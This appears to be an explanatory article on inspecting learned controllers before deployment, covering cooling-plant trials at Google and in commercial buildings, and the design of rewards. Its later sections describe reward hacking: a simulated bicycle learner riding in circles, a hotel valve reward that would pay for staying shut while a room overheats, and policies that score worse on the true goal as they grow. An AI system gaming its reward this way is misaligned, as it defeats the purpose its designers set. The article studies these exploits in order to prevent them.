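# What inspection before use can show about learned controllers

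## What is inspection before use, and what is a learned policy?

A learned controller is a program that operates a physical system using a rule it learned in training, whereas a conventional controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote. Researchers have trained such controllers to run chillers, regulate the climate of buildings, shape the plasma in fusion experiments and move robots. Control engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is a chiller, a plasma or a robot's body.

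Inspection before use means examining a finished design, and accepting or rejecting it, before it has any effect on the world. Engineers routinely inspect bridges, valves and aircraft parts this way. Whether they can do the same for a learned controller depends on what there is to inspect. The requirements for inspection are easiest to see in a static part.

### Inspecting a bracket

At NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, the engineer Ryan McClelland uses commercial software to generate structural parts. A person enters the requirements, and an optimiser removes material where the stress is low until an efficient shape remains. *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2022) describes one such part, a bracket for the balloon-borne telescope EXCITE, which had six written requirements. The bracket had to fit four bolts on one side and three on the other, and to stay clear of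 the 1.35 kg assembly it carried and of the light passing through. It had to survive the parachute shock, at 10 g vertically and 3 g sideways. Its lowest vibration frequency had to exceed 100 Hz, so that the instrument's cooler would not make it shake, and its target mass was 0.2 kg.

An inspector can take these one at a time. The geometry is there to measure in the computer model, and the strength of the alloy is in published tables. For the loads there is finite element analysis, which divides the part into small cells and computes the stress in each. McClelland, in *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications*, asks for a separate load case along each axis and a margin of safety for every case:

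margin = allowable stress / (safety factor × predicted stress) − 1

The factor is generally 1.25 against permanent deformation and 1.4 against outright failure, and any positive margin passes. If the alloy can bear 240 megapascals before it deforms and the analysis predicts a peak of 100, the margin is 0.92.

A few cases can cover a continuous range of loads because the analysis is linear. Halving the load along an axis halves the stress, and reversing it changes only the sign of the stress. A bracket that passes at 10 g therefore also passes at 4 g, so that case doesn't need to be run. Research on jet engine brackets relies on similarly short lists. *DeepJEB* (2024), a dataset of 2,138 generated designs, builds on four standard static loads (horizontal, vertical, diagonal and torsional).

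The predictions for the EXCITE bracket were more accurate for vibration than for strength. In the three vibration-tested versions, the lowest frequency was within 3% of the computed value. But the parts generally failed at loads more than 200% above the prediction, and the machined version outlasted the 3D-printed ones, although the analysis had ranked them in the opposite order. The errors in failure load were on the safe side, which McClelland attributes to the conservative practice of judging a whole part by its most highly stressed point.

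The inspector can do all of this without understanding or trusting the optimiser. NASA quotes McClelland as saying that the parts look "somewhat alien and weird", but their appearance doesn't affect the stress calculation. The optimiser's own model is too coarse to show the stress peaks near the bolts, so McClelland requires a detailed analysis before anyone makes the part.

The check works partly because the object stays the same after inspection. The bracket that flies has the shape that the analyst approved, and if someone edits the model, the analysis has to be run again. The criteria are also known beforehand, though the inspector depends on whoever wrote them. If nobody had thought of the cooler, a bracket that resonated at 80 Hz would have passed. Rejecting a design also wastes little work, because the software needed only about half an hour of one engineer's time and an hour of computing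 to produce one, and nobody has cut metal yet.

Some people generalise from cases like this to argue that narrow AI, meaning a system built for one kind of task, is safer than a system that acts in the world by itself, because people can inspect its proposals before using them. On this view, it matters little if the search that produced a proposal is opaque, so long as people can judge the proposal on its own. Some approaches to safer AI rely on this claim, but critics doubt that it applies to much beyond static designs. A controller is a hard case for the claim because the product people inspect is a rule for acting, and the actions come later.

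### A control rule that a person can read

The household thermostat is the standard example of feedback control. With a setpoint, or target temperature, of 20 °C, it opens the gas valve below 19.5 °C, closes it above 20.5 °C, and leaves it as it is in between. Each action changes the room temperature, which determines the next action. The controller and the plant (the system it controls) therefore form a closed loop.

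Even a thermostat's behavior depends on the house as well as the rule. The house in the textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* is well insulated, so its temperature falls more slowly with the furnace off than it rises with the furnace on. Suppose the room gains 3 °C an hour while heating and loses 1 °C an hour otherwise. The furnace then runs for 20 minutes and stays off for an hour. If the radiators stay hot and go on warming the room at the same rate for ten minutes after the valve closes, the temperature peaks at 21 °C, half a degree above the upper limit. The rule doesn't mention the cycle or the overshoot, but the thermostat is easy to inspect because anyone who knows a few facts about the house can work out both by hand.

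### How trial and error produces a policy

Chiller plants, which supply cold water to large buildings, mostly run on a longer rule of the same readable kind. Engineers program a list, called the Sequence of Operations, that governs when each machine starts and stops and what setpoints it receives. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of a learned controller in place of this list at two sites. That system illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning.

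The state is the plant's condition as the controller receives it, in the form of 50 numbers, such as temperatures, flow rates and whether a machine is on, updated every five minutes. Strictly, these are observations, since sensors never capture everything about a building, but the field, including Luo and colleagues, uses the words loosely. An action is a list of 12 settings, some of them setpoints and some on-off commands. The reward is a single number that scores each step. Here it is the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes, so less energy means more reward. A policy, usually written π, is a rule that maps each state to an action.

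A good policy has to look beyond the next five minutes, because a setting that saves power now may cost more later. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the return, a sum of present and future rewards. In its discounted form the return from step *t* is

G = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward an hour away counts for 89% of an immediate one and a reward a day away for under 6%. The choice of γ is thus a choice about how much the distant future matters. Luo and colleagues did without discounting and cut the sum off after a fixed period, partly because building managers find that easier to understand.

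Training then searches for a policy with a high expected return, often by alternating between two steps. In the evaluation step, the software uses recorded experience to estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the current policy afterwards. In the improvement step, it changes the policy to choose the action with the highest estimate in each state. The new policy generates new experience, and the cycle repeats. Some of the actions have to be experiments. For example, Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from the old rule-based controller, and because that controller had kept many settings constant, the records held little evidence about what other settings would do.

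People choose the sensors, the available actions and the reward, but nobody writes the rule itself. In problems of this size, the rule is encoded in a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose weights are adjusted during training. The network may output the action directly, or it may output estimates of Q. The chiller system uses estimates. At every step, the software draws about 100,000 candidate actions, scores them with its networks and picks from those that pass its constraint checks. In this case, the policy is the whole procedure from sensor reading to chosen action, so an inspector who looked only at the networks would miss part of it.

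### Why reading the result is different

Each of the two numbers in the thermostat's rule has a plain meaning. A network has thousands of weights or many more, and an engineer cannot point to the one that holds the temperature at which a chiller starts. It is also impractical to ignore the weights and tabulate what the network does for every possible combination of sensor readings. Fifty sensors with ten levels each allow 10⁵⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10³³ years.

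That figure overstates the difficulty in some ways, since most combinations never occur (an idle chiller does not draw full power) and a method that checks whole regions of readings at once need not visit every point. It also understates the difficulty, because real sensors distinguish far more than ten levels. In either case, the shortcut used for the bracket does not work here, because a network's response is not linear in its inputs. Sensible behaviour at a high cooling load does not guarantee sensible behaviour at half that load.

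A complete table would still not show what happens over a sequence of actions. This is true even of a rule far simpler than any network, such as pushing back with 0.8 times the error (the distance from the setpoint). On a plant where one unit of push moves the system by one unit, an initial error of 1 shrinks to 0.2 and then to 0.04. On a plant that responds three times as strongly, the same rule overshoots to −1.4, then swings to 1.96, then to −2.74, and the error grows without limit. Each action in the second case still pushes towards the setpoint, so an inspector who read the actions one by one would find nothing wrong.

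In the notation of *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (2024), the plant obeys xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), where *x* is the state and *u* the control input. The policy supplies uₜ = π(xₜ). Substituting the second equation into the first gives the closed loop, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)). The behaviour that matters comes from applying this function repeatedly, so it cannot be predicted from π alone.

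### The weights, the function and the loop

A bracket's shape and material determine how it responds to a load, so inspecting the bracket comes close to inspecting its behaviour. A learned policy can be inspected in three separate ways, by examining its weights, its input-output function or its closed-loop behaviour. Saying that somebody "checked the controller" is therefore ambiguous without specifying which of these they examined.

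The weights are a file of numbers. An inspector can compare that file with an approved copy to confirm that the installed network is the one the engineers tested. This check is useful, but it shows almost nothing about what the network will do.

The input-output function maps each possible reading to the network's output. Engineers can sample it by feeding in readings and looking at the results. Luo and colleagues did this with what they call unit tests. They took a state in which the chillers had a setpoint of 42 °F, moved the setpoint half a degree either way, and compared the model's predicted change in energy use with the change that people who know chillers would expect. Engineers can also prove some properties of the function. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) defines open-loop verification as trying to prove that no input in a given set produces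 an output in a given unsafe set. An engineer might use it to show that the network never calls for more cooling when the water is already close to freezing. Such a proof covers every reading in the input set, including those that nobody sampled, but only one decision at a time.

Closed-loop behaviour is the path that the policy and plant produce together. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, define exactly when that path is safe. The inspector specifies the possible starting states, the allowed disturbances, a goal region, the unsafe states at each step, and a number of steps. The system is safe if, under all allowed disturbances, every starting state leads into the goal region at some step and no path enters an unsafe state at any step. The definition also needs equations for the plant, so a proof about the loop depends on how accurate those equations are,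 and it does not cover what happens after the last step.

The closed loop is the most relevant object to inspect, but also the hardest. Verifiers that treat a network in isolation already scale to large networks, according to Akinwande and colleagues, whereas the best closed-loop solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomous machines.

Whether the inspected object later changes also matters. A frozen policy, whose parameters do not change after deployment, resembles the finished bracket in that respect. The chiller controller of Luo and colleagues was not frozen. They retrained its networks every day on all the data gathered so far, so it is unclear what an approval given in the first week would still cover in the tenth. Freezing the weights also fixes the input-output function, but the closed loop can still change because it includes a machine that ages.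 Chillers lose capacity over months and years as scale and dirt build up inside them and regain it at once after a cleaning, and temperature sensors drift until somebody recalibrates them.

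## Who checks the actions of a learned cooling controller?

In 2016, operators at Google's data centres vetted each change that a learned system proposed for the cooling plant before carrying it out by hand. By 2018 the system was making the changes itself. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how the earlier version worked. Google trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted the site's future power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy the building uses divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could check whether a recommendation would breach the site's operating limits.

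Google reported that this cut cooling energy by 40%, and the PUE overhead (the part above 1) by 15%. A 15% cut in overhead would lower a PUE of 1.20 to 1.17. The published evidence is a graph of one "typical day" of testing, in which PUE drops when the recommendations are on and rises again when they are off. The graph is good evidence of an effect, but weak evidence of performance over a whole year. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40% claim in 2018 for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

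### Why Google stopped vetting each action

The operators prompted the change. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the recommendations had taught operators some useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. Gamble and Gao don't report how many recommendations the operators had rejected, a number that would have shown how much the vetting contributed to safety.

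Every five minutes, the new system took a snapshot of the sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picked the one with the lowest predicted use among those that satisfied the safety constraints. It sent that combination to the data centre, where the local control system verified it and carried it out. This cycle produced 288 decisions a day, and a person who spent two minutes on each would need more than nine and a half hours.

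According to Gamble and Gao, the energy saving grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. They measured the energy used per ton of cooling against the sites' performance before automatic control, so the figures are not comparable with the 40% figure from 2016. A comparison with the past also cannot fully separate the controller's effect from that of other changes at the sites. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. They also say that Google deliberately limited the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, giving up some savings for safety.

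Google listed eight safety mechanisms for the new arrangement:

| Mechanism | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Before the software picks an action | Eliminates actions in which the system has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Before the plant carries out an action | Checks the action against the operators' constraints in the cloud, then against the local control system's own |
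| Constant communication | Throughout | Keeps the cloud software and the plant in contact |
| Continuous monitoring | Throughout | Watches for violations of the safety constraints |
| Automatic failover | After a violation | Moves the system to a neutral state |
| Smooth transfer | During a failover | Prevents sudden changes to the plant |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | After the system leaves AI control | Runs the plant on conventional automation |
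| Human override | At any time | Lets operators overrule any action or end AI control |

Only the checks in the top two rows filter an action before it reaches the machines, and both are done by software. Operators apply their judgement earlier, when they write the constraints, and later, if they notice something wrong and intervene. Under the 2016 arrangement, an operator could reject a recommendation for a reason nobody had written down, whereas the two-layer check can reject an action only for breaking a constraint already in the software.

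### Tuning a loop, choosing a setpoint, moving a valve

Google said that, with the change, the system was "directly controlling" the cooling, which can mean very different amounts of authority for the software. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) sorts learned controllers for heating, ventilation and air conditioning by what the software writes to the plant.

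Beneath most learned systems sits an ordinary loop called a PID controller. It compares a measurement with its setpoint and computes

output = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of the error

where P, I and D are fixed numbers called gains. Technicians usually set the gains by trial and error, for example by raising P until the loop oscillates and then backing off to about half that value.

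A learned tuner changes only the gains. The PID loop still reads the sensor and commands the valve, so this is the least invasive way to attach learning to a plant. The tuner can still make the loop unstable, however. On the plant where a gain of 0.8 worked well, tripling that gain would make the error grow without limit. The formulation in the review therefore restricts the gains to a set that keeps the loop stable, and an engineer with a good model of the loop can work out that set beforehand.

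Software that chooses setpoints leaves the existing control loop to reach them. For example, it might choose 23 °C instead of 22 °C, within a comfort band that people have fixed. It also acts much less often than the loop. A poor choice can waste energy or make a room stuffy, but the equipment's own controls are still in place. A related design combines learning with model predictive control, which plans ahead using forecasts and a model of the building. The loop then follows the planned path.

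A policy has the most authority when it drives the actuators (the valves, dampers and fans) directly. It then replaces the PID loop and has to do everything the loop did. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues find that the replacement is rarely total, because designers tend to keep a constraint-enforcing layer between the policy and the equipment. In one simulated air-handling unit, the reward depended only on how far the room was from 22 °C, and separate logic overrode any action that would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. The policy therefore never had to learn about air quality, and an inspector can read the override without looking at the network.

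Owners can extend a system's authority in stages. The review describes a design that first monitors the plant, then suggests adjustments, and only later sends setpoints itself. Google moved from advice to control in much the same way. People need to check more at each stage, since bad advice has no effect until someone acts on it.

### How the controller in two buildings chose an action

Luo and colleagues describe a trial by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane that shows in much more detail how software can check actions. The two sites were a chiller plant serving several buildings on a university campus and a commercial building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller mainly chose setpoints, but it also decided how many pumps and cooling towers ran, so it had somewhat more authority than one that only chooses setpoints.

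*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this trial as reinforcement learning, but does not count Google's data-centre system without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, describe their core algorithm as similar to the data-centre one. Whichever label fits, both systems predict the results of many possible actions and pick one, and somebody has to check that choice.

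Every five minutes the controller received its 50 observations and had about a minute to choose values for all 12 dimensions of its action. It first generated a list of candidate actions. Even a coarse grid of settings gives about 10 million combinations, so the software discarded those that broke the rules on actions and kept at most 100,000. Most of these were close to the current settings, and a few were further away.

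The software then passed each candidate, along with the observations, to an ensemble of ten neural networks. The networks had the same structure but started from different random weights, and the software used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Each network made 25 predictions for the next 15 minutes, one for energy use and one for each of 24 measurements that had to stay within limits. To be cautious, the software added the standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average before comparing the result with an upper limit. Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.6 °F. The candidate passes if the standard deviation is 0.3 °F, since the total is 44.9 °F, but fails if it is 0.5 °F, since the total is then 45.1 °F.

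The controller usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cycles it explored instead, counting uncertainty in a candidate's favour because the networks would learn more from a surprising result. This meant about 14 experiments a day on a working building, all of which had to pass the same filters. The building management system, the software that normally runs the plant, then made its own safety checks on the chosen action and could alter it before passing it on.

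The trial had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations, and only the action constraints were guaranteed to hold. An action constraint might be that a chiller's setpoint must not exceed 52 °F. The software writes the setpoint, so it can check this exactly. An observation constraint might be that the supply water must stay below 45 °F for the next 15 minutes. This depends on the weather, demand and the machines, so the software has to check it against a prediction, which can be wrong. Luo and colleagues accepted that small violations of the observation constraints would happen.

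The team also kept some decisions away from the networks. Chillers may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so deciding how many to run requires a forecast much longer than 15 minutes. The team wrote rules for that decision by hand. The controller did not set the order in which the chillers start, which can change only every few weeks.

The controller could send recommendations at any time, but they took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the old rule-based program, the Sequence of Operations, if the controller violated a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or produced no action. Staff on either side could also switch the controller off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to flip the switch again before the controller could resume.

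### How much the trial saved

To measure savings, the team alternated daily between the learned controller and the Sequence of Operations at each plant, so that both faced similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. They excluded the two hours after each handover because the previous controller's effects could linger. They then sorted the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within the same band.

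Over three months at each site, the learned controller cut energy use by 9% on the campus and 13% in the commercial building. The comparison was fairly demanding because engineers had tuned the old rules while preparing the sites. The learned controller also met its observation constraints about as often as the old program. It saved some of the energy by running the cooling towers harder to produce colder water, which reduced the chillers' work by more than it increased the towers'.

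These results are much stronger evidence than a single day's graph, but they don't establish a saving for the whole year. The tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the controller did best in cool weather at low load. On hot days at high load, the machines ran near capacity, which left the controller fewer choices it could improve. The system also retrained daily during the trial, and engineers fixed its software, so the percentages measure the combined work of a series of controllers and the people maintaining them.

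### The model that ignored its own actions

Checks before deployment found a fault that would have made the selection procedure useless. Early networks predicted energy use well on recorded data, but their predictions often did not depend on the actions. Because the old program's settings had varied little, a network could score well by predicting energy use from the weather and the load alone.

This is a serious defect in a controller, because if changing the action doesn't change the prediction, all 100,000 candidates look equally good and the choice among them is arbitrary. The ensemble offers little protection, since ten networks that learned from the same records can agree on the same mistake. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) identifies a related gap across the field, where researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy with the energy a system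 goes on to save.

The team's unit tests exposed the fault. Each test changes a setting and compares the model's response with the one experts expect. At a load of around 200 tons of cooling, for example, two chillers use more power than one, but at 800 tons they use less. When a test changed only the number of chillers, the predictions of early models did not change.

As part of the repair, engineers kept only 50 of the 176 available measurements as inputs and divided the network so that each group of predictions used only relevant inputs. This sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, but they accepted that to get a model that responded to actions. Even then, the networks did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. The team therefore trained them only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although the old program had supplied about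 ten times as much.

A few dozen expected relationships eventually generated more tests than anyone could read, so the team combined them into one score:

score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / typical size of the change

The score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. This form of inspection before use detected a fault that the standard accuracy measure had missed. But it varied one setting at a time and examined a single prediction, so it could not show how a day of decisions would unfold. It also covered only relationships that somebody had thought to include.

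### Faults that appeared only in operation

The constraints turned out to contain mistakes. Before the trial, Trane and the building managers had written down every limit they could think of. The managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but nobody had previously asked them to express all their limits mathematically. One resulting constraint compared a temperature with a nested formula of several measurements and adjustable values.

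Once the controller was running, it produced no action in some cycles because the filters had removed every candidate. Limits that are sensible individually can do this together. Suppose one requires a flow of at least 3,000 gallons a minute and another forbids changing the flow by more than 200 at a time. If the flow has fallen to 2,600, no setting satisfies both. The engineers traced the actual conflicts to particular groups of constraints and worked with Trane to correct them. Meanwhile, the Sequence of Operations took over, so the fault reduced the savings but did not leave the plant without a controller.

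Other constraints were too strict but did not block everything. People regularly compared the learned controller's decisions with the old program's, and several times they found the old program taking actions that the learned controller was not allowed to take. Trane agreed to relax those limits. A reviewer could not have found this problem by looking for violations, because the controller was staying within its limits.

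Faulty data also caused problems. Some sensors froze on one value or jumped suddenly, and some reported in different units from the constraints that used their readings. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but engineers found others only by watching the controller closely or by asking why the plant had rejected it.

One episode shows how hard it can be to judge an action by reading it. The supply water could be no warmer than 45 °F, and the controller gave a chiller a setpoint of 47 °F. The setpoint was right, though it looks like a mistake, because the chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one that measured the supply, so the water came out at exactly 45 °F. If a technician had corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setpoint would have produced water 2 °F too warm.

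### Cooling deployments reported in 2025 and 2026

Few learned controllers have such detailed field results. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite an earlier review by Wang and Hong, in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had applied the method in a real building. They also describe a field test by Silvestri and colleagues, whose policy ran a real building's cooling for two months. The policy controlled indoor temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy.

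*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 paper by Zhan and colleagues that reports energy savings of 14–21% in a production data centre. Their method was offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data rather than live experiments. Their result is the most relevant recent figure, and it is well below the 40% that Google announced in 2016. Savings also depend on how much energy was being wasted beforehand. GSA, which manages US federal buildings, measured savings of 4% when it evaluated supervisory control software in an already efficient building, although that software may not have used a learned policy.

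The most ambitious deployment is a reinforcement learning agent for liquid-cooled AI data centres, described by its vendor, Phaidra (2026), in a March 2026 announcement. Phaidra's chief executive, Jim Gao, co-wrote both of Google's accounts. Conventional PID loops react after the coolant warms, a delay of three to five minutes. Phaidra's agent monitors the power drawn by the computers and changes the cooling unit's setpoint in under ten seconds, before the heat arrives. The company reports that temperature overshoot was 75–80% smaller than with well-tuned PID control in tests at live sites, and that the cloud provider CoreWeave is extending the system across its liquid-cooled fleet.

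These figures come from the businesses involved, and they measure temperature stability, so they can't be converted into an energy saving. If the response time is accurate, having a person approve each action would cancel the benefit. In that case, actions have to be checked against limits set beforehand, and Phaidra states that its agent cannot make adjustments that the local control system disallows.

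Other announcements are further from a measured result. The 25% figure in *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* (Tkacik, 2026) comes from a simulated data centre at Penn State. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a proof of concept that was due to start in July 2026. Companies are also still adopting advisory systems. Aligned Data Centers has deployed a product that gives its operators insights into the plant, according to a September 2026 item on Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* page.

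## How can a sensible-looking reward teach the wrong behaviour?

The reward for Luo and colleagues' chiller controller counted only energy use. That reward alone is highest with every chiller off, but separate limits on water temperature ruled this out. Many designers instead put everything they want into the reward. They write the formula before training, so an inspector can read all of it, which isn't possible with the network. But a formula that looks sensible can still give a high score to behaviour nobody wanted. A reward exploit, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on the written reward but defeats its purpose.

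### Why designers add hints to a reward

The most direct reward for a task is often too rare for a learner to learn from. Suppose the rider of a simulated bicycle earns a point only for reaching a distant goal. A rider that starts with random actions falls over within seconds, so every attempt scores zero and the learner has no basis for preferring one action to another. Reward shaping adds terms that guide the learner towards the intended behaviour, such as a small reward for each metre gained.

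Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance a bicycle while steering it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to the account quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It received a reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and no penalty on the other half.

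### A bonus that cancels around a loop

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus and gave a form that avoids them. Klassen's slides on the paper use an example with four squares in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Each step between squares loses 1 point, and the step into the goal earns 100, so going directly from the first square to the goal scores 97.

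If the reward also adds 3 points for each step to the right between squares, a step right earns 2 points overall and a step left loses 1, so the rider gains 1 point per round trip. The example has no discounting, so 100 extra round trips earn as much as reaching the goal, and the best plan is never to finish.

The fix is to give each square a potential, a number that measures how promising it is, and to base the bonus only on changes in potential. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the learner still gains 2 points for a step right but now loses 4 for a step left. It therefore loses 2 points on a round trip, as it did with no bonus. If the goal also has a potential of 9, the bonuses on any route from the first square to the goal add up to 9 points, however long the route is.

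In general, if Φ(s) is the potential of state *s*, the bonus for moving from *s* to *s′* is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the discounted bonuses along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the starting state's appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The potentials must be bounded so that the last term shrinks to zero. The bonus therefore changes every policy's return by −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the first action, and the ranking of policies by return stays the same.

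The same holds for the choice of a single action. Klassen shows algebraically that the expected return Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). If two actions were worth 10 and 8 in a state with potential 3, they are now worth 7 and 5, and the first is still better. Because this is true of any policy, a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Riding ten metres closer would earn 10 points and riding ten metres back would lose 10, so riding in a circle would earn nothing (apart from a small effect of discounting). Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form may change the best policy, unless the designer can assume more about the task.

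The best potential is the expected return itself. Nobody knows that before training, but a rough guess helps. In a grid world where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, Klassen describes a potential of minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. At 20 squares away that gives −25, which is about the number of points the learner will lose on the rest of the trip. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of bonus makes the same updates as one that has no bonus but starts with the potential as its estimate of Q. The bonus therefore gives the learner a head start without changing the task.

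The theorem has two practical limits. If the designer cuts the sum off after a fixed period, as Luo and colleagues did, the potential of the final state no longer vanishes. The designer then has to set it to zero, or the learner can gain by ending the period in a state that only looks promising. More importantly, the theorem guarantees only that the hints do not change which behaviour is best under the original reward, so it does not help if that reward is wrong. Most rewards in control are weighted sums of several goals, such as comfort and energy, and the weights determine which behaviour earns the most reward.

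### The hotel valve that earns by staying shut

Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe a learned controller for the valves that admit chilled water to a hotel's air-conditioning units. Every five minutes it chooses how far each valve should open, from 0 to 100%. The reward for each step is

R = w_c × C + w_e × E − movement charge − opening charge

The comfort term C is 0 while the temperature is within 0.5 °C of its target and falls in stages to −1 at 2 °C. The energy term E depends on whether the unit uses more or less than a target amount:

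- above the target, E = −α × (energy used − target)
- below the target, E = +β × (target − energy used)

The comfort weight w_c is 0.4 and the energy weight w_e is 0.6. The charge rate α is 1.5, or 2.5 for the large air-handling units. The reward for the fan-coil units in individual rooms covers only comfort. The last two terms discourage the controller from moving the valve often or opening it far.

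A bonus for using less than the target looks like a natural way to encourage saving. But Ali and colleagues set the bonus rate β to zero, because otherwise a closed valve would earn reward while comfort collapsed. Some illustrative numbers show the problem. Suppose β were 1.5 and a closed valve saved 0.5 on a normalised energy scale. Once the room is 2 °C too warm, leaving out the small movement and opening charges, the closed valve scores

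0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.5 = −0.40 + 0.45 = +0.05

A comfortable room that uses exactly the target energy scores 0, so the hot room scores higher. The closed valve does even better at first, because the room takes time to warm up and until then the valve gets its bonus with no comfort penalty. The two penalties left out would not correct this, because neither applies to a valve that stays shut. With β at zero, the closed valve scores −0.4 and the comfortable room scores higher.

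The bonus has the same flaw as the reward for approaching the goal. The controller can collect the bonus at every step without getting any closer to what the designer wanted.

However, setting β to zero does not always remove the incentive to keep the valve closed, because a closed valve also avoids the penalty for using more than the target. If a comfortable room needed 0.5 more than the target on the same illustrative scale, it would score −0.45, and the closed valve would again score higher, at −0.4. At these weights, the closed valve scores higher once the excess passes 0.44, or 0.27 with the higher penalty rate for air-handling units. The deployed target is the 5th percentile over active steps, so ordinary operation will usually exceed it. Whether the excess gets large enough to favour the closed valve depends on how the energy figures are scaled, which an inspector would want to check.

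The comfort term stops falling at an error of 2 °C. A room 6 °C too warm therefore scores the same as one 2 °C too warm, and the learner gains nothing by cooling the warmer room slightly. In one simulated training run for a second hotel, the controller spent between 11% and 51% of its steps beyond the 2 °C limit.

Ali and colleagues present the closed valve as a design argument and report no training run with a positive bonus. The controller has run only in shadow mode, in which the software logs its actions without carrying them out. The case is therefore good evidence that people can find an exploit by reading a reward, but it doesn't show a controller using one.

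### Penalties that the learner has to incur first

Designers often try to prevent dangerous behaviour by subtracting reward for it. People in the field also call this shaping, although a penalty is supposed to change which policy is best. A policy that behaves dangerously can still score highest if it gains more reward elsewhere than the penalty removes. The learner also estimates return from experience, so a penalty for overheating cannot affect those estimates until something has overheated.

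In *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) measured how much overheating this kind of training can involve. At Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, they trained controllers on a simulated data centre with an air temperature limit of 32 °C. The reward favoured low power use and temperatures near a chosen target, and it deducted points whenever the temperature was more than 1.5 °C from the target. The controllers trained for 50 simulated days, making a decision every 15 minutes.

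Over those 4,800 decisions, there were more than 1,000 violations in some settings. The count rose fastest in the first ten days. A cautious target of 21 °C did not solve the problem, because some violations were still more than 15 °C over the limit.

The penalty eventually worked. In a one-year test after training, the controllers held the temperature close to the target and used 20–25% less power than the simulator's built-in controller. An inspector who saw only that year would have no reason to suspect the overheating during training. Such overheating hardly matters in a simulator, but it rules out learning from scratch in a working data hall. Wang and colleagues cut the violations by 94.5–99% by starting from a copy of a safe controller and correcting unsafe actions before the plant carried them out.

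### Experiments with flawed rewards

Some researchers have put flaws into rewards on purpose, because anecdotes can't establish how readily learners find exploits. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this in four simulations: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game. For each, they defined a true reward and at least one flawed substitute, nine substitutes in all. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured a goal by the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the road network. They trained policies on the substitutes, scored them on the true reward, and repeated this with neural networks whose sizes differed by factors of 100 to 10,000.

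In five of the nine cases, more capable policies did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden, because the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour once the network was large enough.

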